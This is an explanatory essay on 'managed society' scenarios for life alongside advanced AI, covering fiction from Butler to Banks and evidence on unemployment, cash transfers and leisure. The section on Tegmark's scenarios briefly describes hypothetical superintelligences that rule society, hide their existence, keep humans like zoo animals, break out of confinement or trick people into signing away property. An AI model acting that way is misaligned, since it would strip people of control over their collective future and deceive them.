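# Managed-society scenarios for human life alongside advanced AI

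## What a managed society is, and why AI brings the idea back

In a managed society, one dominant system provides for people and steers their work, leisure and wants. The manager, meaning whatever does the steering, can be a state, a machine, a set of AI systems, or the people who own the machines. Political writers and novelists have described such societies since at least 1840, mostly as warnings and sometimes as proposals. For most of the idea's history, the manager was either a large body of officials or a machine that nobody knew how to build. Progress in artificial intelligence has made such a machine easier to imagine, and some heads of AI companies now borrow from the old books when they describe the future they expect.

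### What counts as managed

The manager is by far the largest supplier of food, housing, medical care and safety. It also decides, or strongly influences, whether people work, what work they do and how they spend the rest of the day. More deeply, it influences what people want before they choose, whether through upbringing, habit, advice, drugs or narrowing the options they see. People in a fully managed society cannot easily leave it, or change how it runs or who runs it.

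Societies can meet this definition to different degrees. A monastery feeds its monks and schedules their whole day, but they can leave for a larger society that works differently. A mining town where one company owns the houses and the shop and provides the only jobs fits the definition better, at least for families who cannot afford the fare out.

A managed society differs from rule by terror in how well it provides for people and why they comply. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party keeps most people poor and controls them through surveillance and fear. In a managed society, most people comply because life is comfortable. Both systems shape what people want, and a kindly manager may watch people as closely as the Party does.

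An ordinary welfare state also provides for its residents, but it lacks most of the other features of a managed society. If it pays every adult, say, 2,000 euros a month, residents can spend the money in competing shops, take or refuse jobs, vote the government out and emigrate with their savings. The society would be a managed one if the same payment depended on following a daily programme, one system supplied nearly all goods and also recommended courses, films and friends, and the money were worthless abroad.

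A managed life is not bad by definition. Much of the dispute is about autonomy, which means living by one's own choices and values and being able to examine and revise them. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good; a seat-belt law is a mild example. Critics of managed life usually hold that constant paternalism gradually reduces autonomy, even when each intervention helps. A defender can answer that hunger, illness and dull work also limit people's choices, so a manager that removes them may leave people freer than before.

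### The main models

The idea of benevolent machines ruling people is much older than the computer. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, describe a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler expected machines one day to be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He thought people would probably gain from their "state of domestication under the beneficent rule of the machines", because the machines would still rely on them for food, repairs and building their offspring. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler was more pessimistic, and feared that machines would live off people's preference for material over spiritual interests while human bodies degenerated. E. M. Forster, whose 1909 story describes the earliest machine-run society in the table below, acknowledged Butler's influence.

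Of the other authors in the table, Alexis de Tocqueville was a French political writer, and B. F. Skinner was an American psychologist who set out a programme in a novel. Aldous Huxley, Jack Williamson, Kurt Vonnegut and Iain M. Banks wrote fiction.

| Model | Date | Manager | What is managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville, *Democracy in America*, second volume | 1840 | A mild, centralised democratic state | Security, comforts, small everyday decisions |
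| Forster, *The Machine Stops* | 1909 | A worldwide machine | Food, housing, medicine, contact between people |
| Huxley, *Brave New World* | 1932 | A world state | Birth, upbringing, work, pleasure |
| Williamson, *With Folded Hands* | 1947 | Robots built to protect people | Safety, and with it any activity that carries risk |
| Skinner, *Walden Two* | 1948 | Planners who apply a science of behaviour | Upbringing, work, habits |
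| Vonnegut, *Player Piano* | 1952 | Engineers and executives with their computers | Jobs, incomes, consumer goods |
| Banks, the Culture novels | 1987–2012 | Machines far cleverer than people | Material supply, defence, the running of habitats |

Humans are in charge in four of the seven, so the older literature is as much about officials and experts as about machines. Much of it applies to AI only if an AI system would behave as officials do. The list also tends to be pessimistic. Tegmark (2017), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that visions of the future, from *The Terminator* to *The Hunger Games*, are almost all dystopian. He compared humanity to a student who comes for career advice and can picture only a cancer ward or a jail.

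### Tegmark's scenarios

Tegmark's remedy was to describe twelve futures, good and bad, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Several of them involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. How people would fare beside it depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue either what its makers or users intend or what is good for people. These two aims can conflict, since a system may do exactly what its owners intend while the people in its care do badly.

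The benevolent dictator scenario is the closest to a managed society in the full sense. In Conn's summary (*AI Aftermath Scenarios*, 2017), everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In the book, the AI divides the Earth into sectors with different laws, so that pious people and pleasure-seekers can each live under laws that suit them, and people can travel between sectors. In every sector, it forbids weapons, escaping surveillance and building a rival superintelligence. Disease, poverty and crime are gone, but some inhabitants are still unhappy because humans have no say in their collective future or because their lives feel hollow.

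The protector god looks after people too, but only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. People can't petition or vote against a manager they don't believe in. The zookeeper is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI holds all the power that matters in both the zookeeper and benevolent dictator scenarios. In Conn's summary, the clearest difference between the two is whether people like the arrangement, and a manager that can steer what people want might be able to make them like it.

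In the enslaved god scenario, humans confine the superintelligence and put it to work. Tegmark described such a machine in a 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. It is cut off from the internet and makes unimaginable technology and wealth "for whoever controls it". The person or group in control is the manager in this scenario. Tegmark worries that such power corrupts and that the machine may break out.

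Two of the scenarios are utopias without a single ruler. In the libertarian one, humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running as software) and superintelligences live together peacefully because all of them respect property rights. Staying unmanaged depends on people keeping their property, and in the book Tegmark raises the possibility that the cleverest machines could trick them into signing it away. The egalitarian utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. It has no superintelligence, though it is often grouped with the scenarios that do. Conn lists only humans, cyborgs and uploads, and a German leaflet for the book from the bookseller Lehmanns says this world has neither superintelligence nor property. It is a useful comparison for the other scenarios because it provides for people without a superhuman manager. The gatekeeper scenario has a superintelligence that blocks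 the creation of any rival and otherwise interferes as little as it can.

Tegmark also asked readers which of the twelve they would choose. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to complete the book's online questionnaire. The questions covered whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and what a future civilisation should strive for. In the TED talk, Tegmark summarised a recent poll on the same matters, very probably this one. Tegmark said that most people wanted superintelligence, but they agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and some wanted machines alone to rule. There was "total disagreement" about the role of humans, according to Amara's transcript of the talk.

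These respondents were self-selected. People who find a survey through a book on superintelligence and choose to answer it are likely to be more interested in the technology than their neighbours, and may well be fonder of it. Even a sample of fourteen thousand does not correct for that. A national survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 found less enthusiasm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents gave most weight to human extinction or enfeeblement and concentrated power as reasons against developing it, and to solving large problems and creating abundance as reasons in favour.

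That survey also has limitations. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions with people who would never accept it. Someone in the first group could have told Tegmark in 2017 that they wanted superintelligence without contradicting themselves. Neither survey shows that people would choose to live under a manager, and the American one had no question about it.

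### AI in late 2026, and what its builders read

No superintelligence exists in December 2026, but AI has been approaching it quickly. In January, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers had handed over almost all their coding. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Models now work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also speed up the development of their successors. In January, AI already wrote much of the code at Anthropic, and Amodei thought one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next on its own. He also granted that progress may be far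 slower than he imagines.

For a managed society, the number and speed of AI systems matter as much as their intelligence. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a country of 60 million people had 6 million copies (both figures are invented) running at the lowest of those speeds, each copy would do the work of ten people, and the country would have the equivalent of one full-time attendant for every inhabitant. No human bureaucracy could afford that many staff. Tocqueville's state had to manage people by uniform rules, but an AI manager could treat each person separately.

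Amodei, whose company sells AI, sees the danger of a managed society. Among the ways AI could change life for the worse without attacking anyone, the essay lists people being "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them what to do and say at all times. These people lead a "good" life that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment. Amodei does not think this outcome is inevitable, and he holds that people can find purpose without being the best at anything.

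The old books still come up in discussions of AI. The essay's section on economic disruption is headed "Player piano", after Vonnegut's novel, but the title is the only link, and the section itself is about labour markets and wealth. Amodei's more hopeful essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, took its name from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. Daily Maverick (2024) describes the poem as a fond picture of people at play while benign machines do the drudgery, though other readers have found it ironic. The same essay praised the values of Banks's Culture as a winning strategy, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called Banks's novels the best picture of a future after AI matches human abilities. Language Log's *The future of AI* (2024) credits Banks with motivating Elon Musk since his student days, and calls it puzzling that this should lead to support for would-be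 authoritarians. These titles and remarks show what these people have read, but they are poor evidence of what their companies will build.

### Questions for every model

The models differ so much in date and purpose that a general verdict on "managed life" would mean little. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Who sets the manager's goals? In the enslaved god scenario it is whoever holds the machine, and in *Walden Two* it is the planners. Perfect alignment settles nothing until someone has said with whom.
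2. How do people come to want what they want? If the manager had a hand in it, their approval is weaker evidence that the arrangement is good for them.
3. Does the manager need the people? Butler's machines were kind because they did. Amodei makes the corresponding point about politics: democracy ultimately rests on the population being necessary to the economy, and the bargain may stop working once it is not.
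4. Can people leave the arrangement or replace the manager? Under the benevolent dictator they can move from one sector to another whenever they please, but every sector has the same ruler, and building a rival is against the law.

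## Work: what happens when people are provided for but not needed

Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is set in an America that feeds and houses everyone but has work for only a few. Vonnegut got the idea at General Electric, where in 1949 he saw a computer-controlled milling machine cut rotor blades, a task that had needed an expensive machinist. In a 1973 interview he said that it made perfect sense to let "a little clicking box" make the decisions, but that it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs. A manager that no longer needs people can still give them goods. It is harder to say whether it can also give them whatever else they got from work, though there is considerable evidence on the question.

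### *Player Piano*, step by step

The change begins during a third world war. With most workers at the front, engineers and executives learn to run the factories with a handful of people by having machines copy skilled workers. In the town of Ilium, the young engineer Paul Proteus and two colleagues recorded the hand movements of a master machinist, Rudy Hertz, on a tape that now runs the lathes without him. When Proteus meets him in a bar years later, Hertz is an old man with nothing to do, but he is still proud that they chose him.

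Ten years after the war, a giant computer called EPICAC XIV works out how many cars, refrigerators and other goods the country will make, how many engineers, executives and officials it needs to make them, and what test scores separate useful people from useless ones. The state tests the young, and high scorers go on to college and the remaining careers. Nearly everyone else chooses between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which the public calls the Reeks and Wrecks. The Corps mends roads with far more people than the work requires.

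These people are not poor. In Homestead, across the river from the factories, they live in mass-produced houses full of appliances, and the system deducts the payments from their wages. In one scene, officials show a visiting ruler round the home of a statistically average family. The washing machine has broken, and the wife doesn't mind doing the laundry in a tub because it gives her something to do.

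Cleverness does not protect people's jobs for long. Bud Calhoun, an engineer who cannot stop inventing, builds a device that does his job, and it replaces him and everyone else in the same post.

Lasher, a minister who leads the rebels, says people in Homestead are miserable because Americans had learned for generations to judge themselves by their economic usefulness, and automation took away their chance to be useful but left that standard in place. Proteus joins the rebels and becomes their figurehead. During the uprising, crowds smash machines all over Ilium, including essential ones, and the army surrounds the town. Before the leaders surrender, they see a delighted crowd at the railway station watching Calhoun and others repair a vending machine for a drink that hardly anyone liked.

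Readers can take this ending as a joke about people who never learn, because the people of Ilium immediately start rebuilding the system that made them useless. They can also take it as a diagnosis of the discontent of the townspeople, who may not have objected to the machines themselves and would have tolerated them if they had still had something to repair.

### Huxley's manager keeps people working

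Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers of the world state in Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), deals with the same problem by refusing to automate. The lower castes do seven and a half hours of light work a day. Mond explains that the state could easily cut this to three or four hours, but when it gave the whole of Ireland a four-hour day, the only results were unrest and a large rise in the use of soma, the state's pleasure drug. Since then the government has left thousands of labour-saving inventions unused. It could make all its food in factories, but keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. Mond defends this policy on the grounds that doing otherwise would be "sheer cruelty" and that every change threatens stability.

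Huxley invented the Irish trial, and the only account of it in the novel comes from Mond, who has a policy to defend. It is also a poor experiment, because the state had bred and conditioned the Irish workers for a full working day, making them the people least likely to enjoy a short one. Mond could have conditioned a new generation for leisure and tried again. Real studies of joblessness have a similar weakness, because nearly everybody in them grew up expecting to work.

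Mond in *Brave New World* and the government in *Player Piano* both create work that production doesn't require. Mond's labourers don't know this, but the men of the Reeks and Wrecks can tell from how many of them are standing round one hole in the road. Huxley and Vonnegut thus leave open whether work must be necessary to do people good, or whether it only has to seem necessary.

### What people lose with a job

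A job gives people an income and contact with others outside the family, and it may make them feel needed. A managed society replaces the income. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda drew up the best-known list of the other benefits. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) summarises them as a time structure, social contact, a share in a collective purpose, identity and status, and regular activity.

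Jahoda's list grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian factory village where people lost their income and everything on the list at once. The textile mill closed in 1929. More than two years later, ten psychologists spent some 120 working days there, and Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in 1933 in a book known in English as *Marienthal*. Only one family in five still had a member in regular work. People had far more time to read, but stopped borrowing books from the workers' library. Most clubs declined, except for a few that offered financial benefits, such as a cycling club that included insurance. From a hidden spot, the researchers timed people crossing the main street and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Oeser adds in a 1939 summary of the study that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals.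 The researchers classed 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken.

Many Marxists had expected mass unemployment to start a revolution. People in Marienthal became apathetic instead, which makes the riot at the end of *Player Piano* less plausible. The women, who had also lost factory wages, fared somewhat differently. They still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues regarded them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

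People in Marienthal were also hungry. When a dog disappeared, its owner assumed someone had eaten it and no longer bothered to report the loss. Families' mood closely followed their income. Those classed as unbroken had about 34 shillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while those in the two worst groups had between 19 and 25. So we can't learn from Marienthal what joblessness does to people who are provided for. Jahoda went back in late 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could cure the resignation. She said this in support of a work scheme run by an authoritarian government she opposed.

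Later researchers had much larger samples. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) pooled 237 studies that compared people at a single time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by 0.51 standard deviations, which means the typical unemployed person was more distressed than roughly 70% of employed people. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, against 16% of people with jobs. The gap was wider for men than for women, and for manual workers than for office workers.

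Some of that gap exists because distressed people are more likely to lose a job and less likely to find one. Paul and Moser thought this effect was weak, and concluded that unemployment does cause distress, based on studies that followed people over time. Gedikli and colleagues pooled 46 samples from rich countries and found a smaller average gap of 0.32 standard deviations, with evidence of causation in both directions. In their model, poor well-being had a stronger effect on unemployment than unemployment had on well-being. But the gap was 0.76 for people who had been out of work for more than a year or two, so they didn't seem to get used to being unemployed.

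If unemployment harmed people only through lost income, generous benefits should prevent most of the harm. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more harm in countries with weak protection for the unemployed and unequal incomes. In *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, the size of benefits made no difference to mental health, though few of those studies examined this. Money probably softens the blow of losing a job, but we can't tell by how much from these comparisons between countries.

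### Money without losing work

Experiments with cash come closer to the provision half of a managed society. The largest recent American one is the guaranteed-income trial run by OpenResearch, a non-profit research group that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports the trial's effects on work. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Employment in the $1,000 group fell by about 2 percentage points, and people worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. A companion paper by Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental distress eased in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second.

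Critics of guaranteed income focused on the fall in work, though supporters pointed out that it was small. For the managed society, the result mainly shows that most people keep their jobs when a temporary payment covers part of their costs. Nobody in the trial could expect to live on the payment for life.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning, so only luck separated the groups. Winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for more than a decade without fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners cut their yearly earnings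 by only about 1% of the prize. Someone who won the equivalent of $100,000 would earn about $1,000 less a year, mostly by working a little less.

This is good evidence against the idea that unearned wealth ruins people. But the winners could choose how much to work, and their employers still wanted them. People in Homestead have the money but neither of those advantages.

### Work compared with cash

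*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated pay from work among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who are barred from formal jobs and live largely on aid. The camps are a grim version of a society that provides for people but does not need their labour. On an average day, men in the study spent two and a half hours doing nothing.

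The researchers assigned 745 adults at random to three groups:

- The work group filled in picture sheets showing what their neighbours were doing, four times a day, on about three days a week for eight weeks. They earned 450 taka a week, roughly $5.30, which probably doubled what they could consume.
- The cash group received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute survey once a week.
- The control group received 50 taka for the same survey.

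By the end, the work group scored 0.21 higher than the control group on a standardised index of mental and social well-being. The cash group scored 0.06 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People with work were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Cash raised life satisfaction, much as it did for the Swedish winners, but had little effect on the rest of the index.

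The workers seemed to recognize that the work benefited them. When the researchers offered one more week of work, about 70% of the group were willing to do it without pay. About 55% preferred unpaid work even when the alternative was a short survey that paid 200 taka, as much as the average refugee had in savings.

Hussam and colleagues then looked for the reason. To test whether structure mattered, they gave some randomly chosen workers a calendar with all their working days marked. The calendar made no difference to well-being, though workers without one also had a schedule to keep. The work group and the cash group reported spending their days similarly. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the extra conversations happened on days off. People who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the others.

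Feeling needed was a better explanation. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the most valuable member of their family, and work raised this ranking by 0.17 standard deviations more than cash did. Men accounted for nearly all of the difference. They ranked themselves higher when given work, while cash alone seemed to lower their ranking. Women felt more valuable to their families with either. The experiment didn't vary the sense of being needed directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The men also came from a conservative community in which they expected to be breadwinners, which matters when interpreting the result.

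The job was close to make-work. The researchers designed it for the experiment and told people that aid organisations could use the information to plan better services. So work created partly for the workers' sake can still do them good, at least for two months and while they believe in its purpose. This fits Mond's view. To repeat it for a whole population, a manager would have to find tasks with a believable purpose when machines could do all of them better, or deceive people about the purpose. The conditions were also unusual. About 78% of the refugees screened positive for depression at the start, the job took two and a half hours on a working day, and the employer was kind.

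### If nobody had a job

An unemployed person today has less money than their employed neighbours, breaks the social norm that people should work, and may feel useless. If a manager provided for everyone and employed no one, nobody would have employed neighbours to be compared with, and the norm might not exist.

Some evidence suggests that unemployment hurts people in large part because it breaks the expectation that they should work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow unemployed people into retirement. Their lives changed very little, since they had no job before or after, but their life satisfaction rose, probably because nobody expects a pensioner to work. Gedikli and colleagues compared countries and found that unemployment did far more harm where people felt most strongly that everyone should work, with a gap of 1.25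 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 where that belief was weaker. However, this result leaves out one very large study, and the two figures are almost equal when it is included.

In the village of Marienthal, however, men without work were apathetic even though they could see that nearly everyone was in the same position. But they were also poor, remembered having a trade, and knew that other towns still had factories.

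An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that losing a job lowers a person's life satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale. If 0.4 of that comes from lost income, 0.4 from stigma and 0.2 from feeling useless, a society that paid everyone and employed no one would remove most of the harm. If the shares are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, half the harm would remain. Studies of unemployment measure the total loss. The refugee experiment held income steady, but no study has yet separated stigma from feeling useless well enough to show which version is closer to the truth.

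Other effects would appear only if everyone stopped working at the same time. People would have company during the day, which an unemployed person among workers lacks. But a capable enough manager would take over unpaid work as well as paid jobs. Housework kept the women of Marienthal busy all day and needed by their families, and in *Player Piano* the washing machine has already taken some of that away. If machines also cooked, taught children and nursed the sick better than relatives could, people could be needed only for something else, such as their company.

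No study covers people who grew up without expecting a job. John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both written about how such people might spend their leisure. Research on unemployment covers people who expected to work, so it is a much better guide to the generation that would live through the loss of jobs than to their grandchildren.

### AI and jobs in 2026

The labour market in 2026 is nowhere near Vonnegut's. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had caused widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where language models could help with or take over the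 largest share of tasks.

Young people are the exception. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid.

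Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. Young people's jobs in more and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, and exposed occupations employ more graduates. For the youngest workers, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to about 9 when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates, and to 8, no longer clearly different from zero, when they also adjusted for interest rates and working from home. Education may explain the difference instead of AI, or AI may affect graduates more because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. The gap is also wider in the ADP data than in national surveys.

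Other studies, by Chandar (2025), Gimbel and colleagues (2025), and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), found no broad decline in American jobs exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Danish records. These results fit with the ADP figures better than they may seem to, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change among them barely moves the total. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

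If AI is the cause, it is keeping young people out of some careers, as the tests do in *Player Piano*, but it has not yet replaced experienced workers like the novel's machinist, Rudy Hertz. Unlike the young people in the novel, most of those affected have found other jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because less exposed occupations took on more young workers.

### Why Amodei expects a larger change

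Amodei accepts that AI was probably not displacing many workers when he wrote the "Player piano" section of his essay in January 2026. He predicts, as he first did in 2025, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Amodei starts with how economies recovered from earlier automation. Machines first took over parts of farm work and made each farmer more productive. Even when machines do 90% of a job, people can stay employed by doing ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines did almost everything on the farm, and people moved to factories and then to offices. Amodei gives four reasons why this pattern may not hold with AI. It is improving faster than people can retrain. It covers so many mental abilities that it will also be good at the new jobs. Within each field, it has tended to progress from weaker to stronger performance,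 so it may leave behind people of lower ability, who cannot solve the problem by retraining. Developers also find and fix its weaknesses, often within months, whereas people had lasting work doing what older machines could not.

Breadth is the most important of these. Amodei concedes that speed alone would make the transition painful but would not prevent a recovery. If AI can also do the new jobs, however, displaced workers have no obvious work to move to.

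Economists' standard reply is that people have a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at, so they can specialise in it even if machines are better at everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot costs $2 an hour to run and does 1,000 times as much accounting in an hour as a person, but only 100 times as much gardening. The person should garden. But if anyone can get more robots at $2 an hour, an hour of human gardening is worth only 2 cents, which could be less than the cost of arranging the work. Amodei makes the same point. The economists' reply is stronger if robots or computing power stay scarce, because the price of robot time would then rise, and human wages would rise with it.

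He is also sceptical of the other common replies. He thinks slow adoption by companies will only delay the change, and that robots will later take over the physical work people move into. He is less certain about jobs where customers want a human, but doubts there are enough of them for nearly everyone.

Amodei's remedies are mostly about income. He wants better data on displacement, more giving by the rich, and higher taxes on the enormous gains he expects, and he urges companies to use AI to do more work rather than employ fewer people. He also suggests that rich companies might keep paying employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense. That would spare people the poverty of Marienthal, but the refugee experiment suggests that some of them, especially those used to supporting a family, would still miss the work. Amodei sees all these measures as ways to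 gain time before AI can do everything, and hopes that AI will by then help redesign the economy.

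## Leisure: how free time is filled

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to find free time harder to handle than work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay from the start of the Depression, he predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or major rise in population. People might then work fifteen hours a week in three-hour shifts, largely for their own contentment. Keynes thought the habit of working was too old to drop quickly, but that three hours a day would satisfy it in most people.

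Even so, Keynes looked ahead with "dread", because people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". He saw the rich as an advance guard for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed to find a good use for their time. Many wives of well-off men, he wrote, were having nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. He thought later generations would do better with practice. His evidence was mostly his impression of the wealthy. Far more people have leisure now, and researchers have records of how they use it.

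### How the forecast has fared

Keynes was about right on income. Real income per head in Switzerland is roughly six times what it was in 1930, according to *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse. Working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. Full-time Swiss workers worked about 47 hours a week in 1930 and work about 35 today, after allowing for holidays and absences. *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024) gives 35 to 42 hours for full-time workers in rich countries and reports that the decline has levelled off in recent decades.

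In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) draw on surveys from 160 countries and call the prediction entirely wrong for people of prime working age. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and average about the same now, because more women took paid jobs as men's hours fell. Hours did fall for the young and the old, which Gethin and Saez attribute to schools and public pensions rather than to higher incomes as such. Their figures exclude cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, so they don't show whether people have more free time overall.

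Over a longer period, the trend looks more like the one Keynes expected. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) reports that working hours worldwide have fallen by 34% since 1800, from 60–65 hours a week to about 40. People took 35 to 40% of the productivity gains as leisure and the rest as higher output. These figures start a century earlier than the American ones and seem to cover workers rather than all adults.

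Economists and philosophers have several explanations for why people kept working. Keynes noted that some needs arise only from comparison with other people and may have no limit. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who both want the longest yacht in the world. Avenir Suisse adds that higher wages make every hour off more expensive. Gethin and Saez think labour law, pensions and other collective decisions matter more than either.

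All of these explanations assume that somebody will still pay people to work. Bostrom points out that if AI did everything better and more cheaply, a billionaire might still want a longer yacht but could not get one by working. So people's choice to work more than fifteen hours a week, when they could afford not to, is weak evidence of what they would do if they could not find paid work.

### What people do with extra time

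Young American men are a useful case because their working hours fell while their entertainment improved. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) compared time diaries from 2004–2007 with diaries from 2014–2017. In the later period, men aged 21 to 30 worked 1.8 hours less a week and had 2.3 hours more leisure. They spent 2.7 hours more on video games and other recreational computing, so they spent slightly less time on all other leisure.

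People with more spare time would play more even if games never improved. Aguiar and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of better games. They used the 2008 recession, which cut work by different amounts in different states and industries, to estimate how young men divide up additional leisure. When leisure rose by 1%, recreational computing rose by about 2.5%. At that rate, young men's extra free time should have raised their computing by 22%. It rose by 60%, and the researchers attribute the other 38 percentage points to better games and devices. They calculate that these improvements cut young men's working hours by about 2%, nearly half of the total fall.

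That last step depends on assumptions about how readily people trade work for leisure, and the diaries cannot show whether gaming is habit-forming. *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, draws a different conclusion from an earlier version of the study. Young men without jobs played 2.5 hours more a week, but their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours, and they spent 4.7 hours more on education and looking for work. Gaming had mostly replaced other pastimes. On either interpretation, few young men gave up work to play.

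Older people have much more time to fill. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 75 and over had 7.4 hours of leisure a day in 2025, compared with 3.9 hours at ages 35 to 44. Television took up half of all leisure in the population as a whole. Among people over 65 in 2010, those without jobs had 2.4 hours more leisure a day than those with jobs, and spent 1.7 hours more watching television but only about 12 minutes more reading, according to the Bureau's *Charts by Topic*. The Bureau's *Leisure time and older Americans* (2007) makes the same comparison for 2005 and reports 1.3 hours more television and half an hour more reading. People who still work at 70 are probably healthier than those who don't, so retirement may not explain the whole difference.

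Most retired people say they are content, though Keynes might have taken the preceding figures as proof that he was right to worry. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that over 90% of retirees in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. In one study it cites, well-being barely changed for about 70% of people when they retired, and dipped and then recovered for another 25%. That study covered only people who lived for about eight years after retiring. The 20 to 30% of retirees who feel forced to retire fare more like the unemployed. Retirement also appears to speed up the loss of memory and other mental abilities.

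Older people who volunteer do better on many of these measures. Chan and colleagues found benefits from as little as one hour a week, with little further gain after two, far below Keynes's fifteen hours. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may not cause all of the benefit. The gains are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, much as the refugees in Bangladesh gained most from work that made them feel valuable.

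Retired people are probably the closest existing match for a population with an income, free time and no job. But other people think retirees have earned their rest, and charities and grandchildren still need them.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if nobody needed them for anything. He assumes that AI is safe and well governed and that everyone is rich. The world is then post-instrumental, meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort.

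Bostrom distinguishes two problems, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. The first, shallow redundancy, is the loss of jobs. Bostrom considers it relatively superficial and thinks a better leisure culture could deal with it. Schools would teach people to enjoy and appreciate things rather than to be useful, and adults would spend their time on art, sport, nature, food and conversation.

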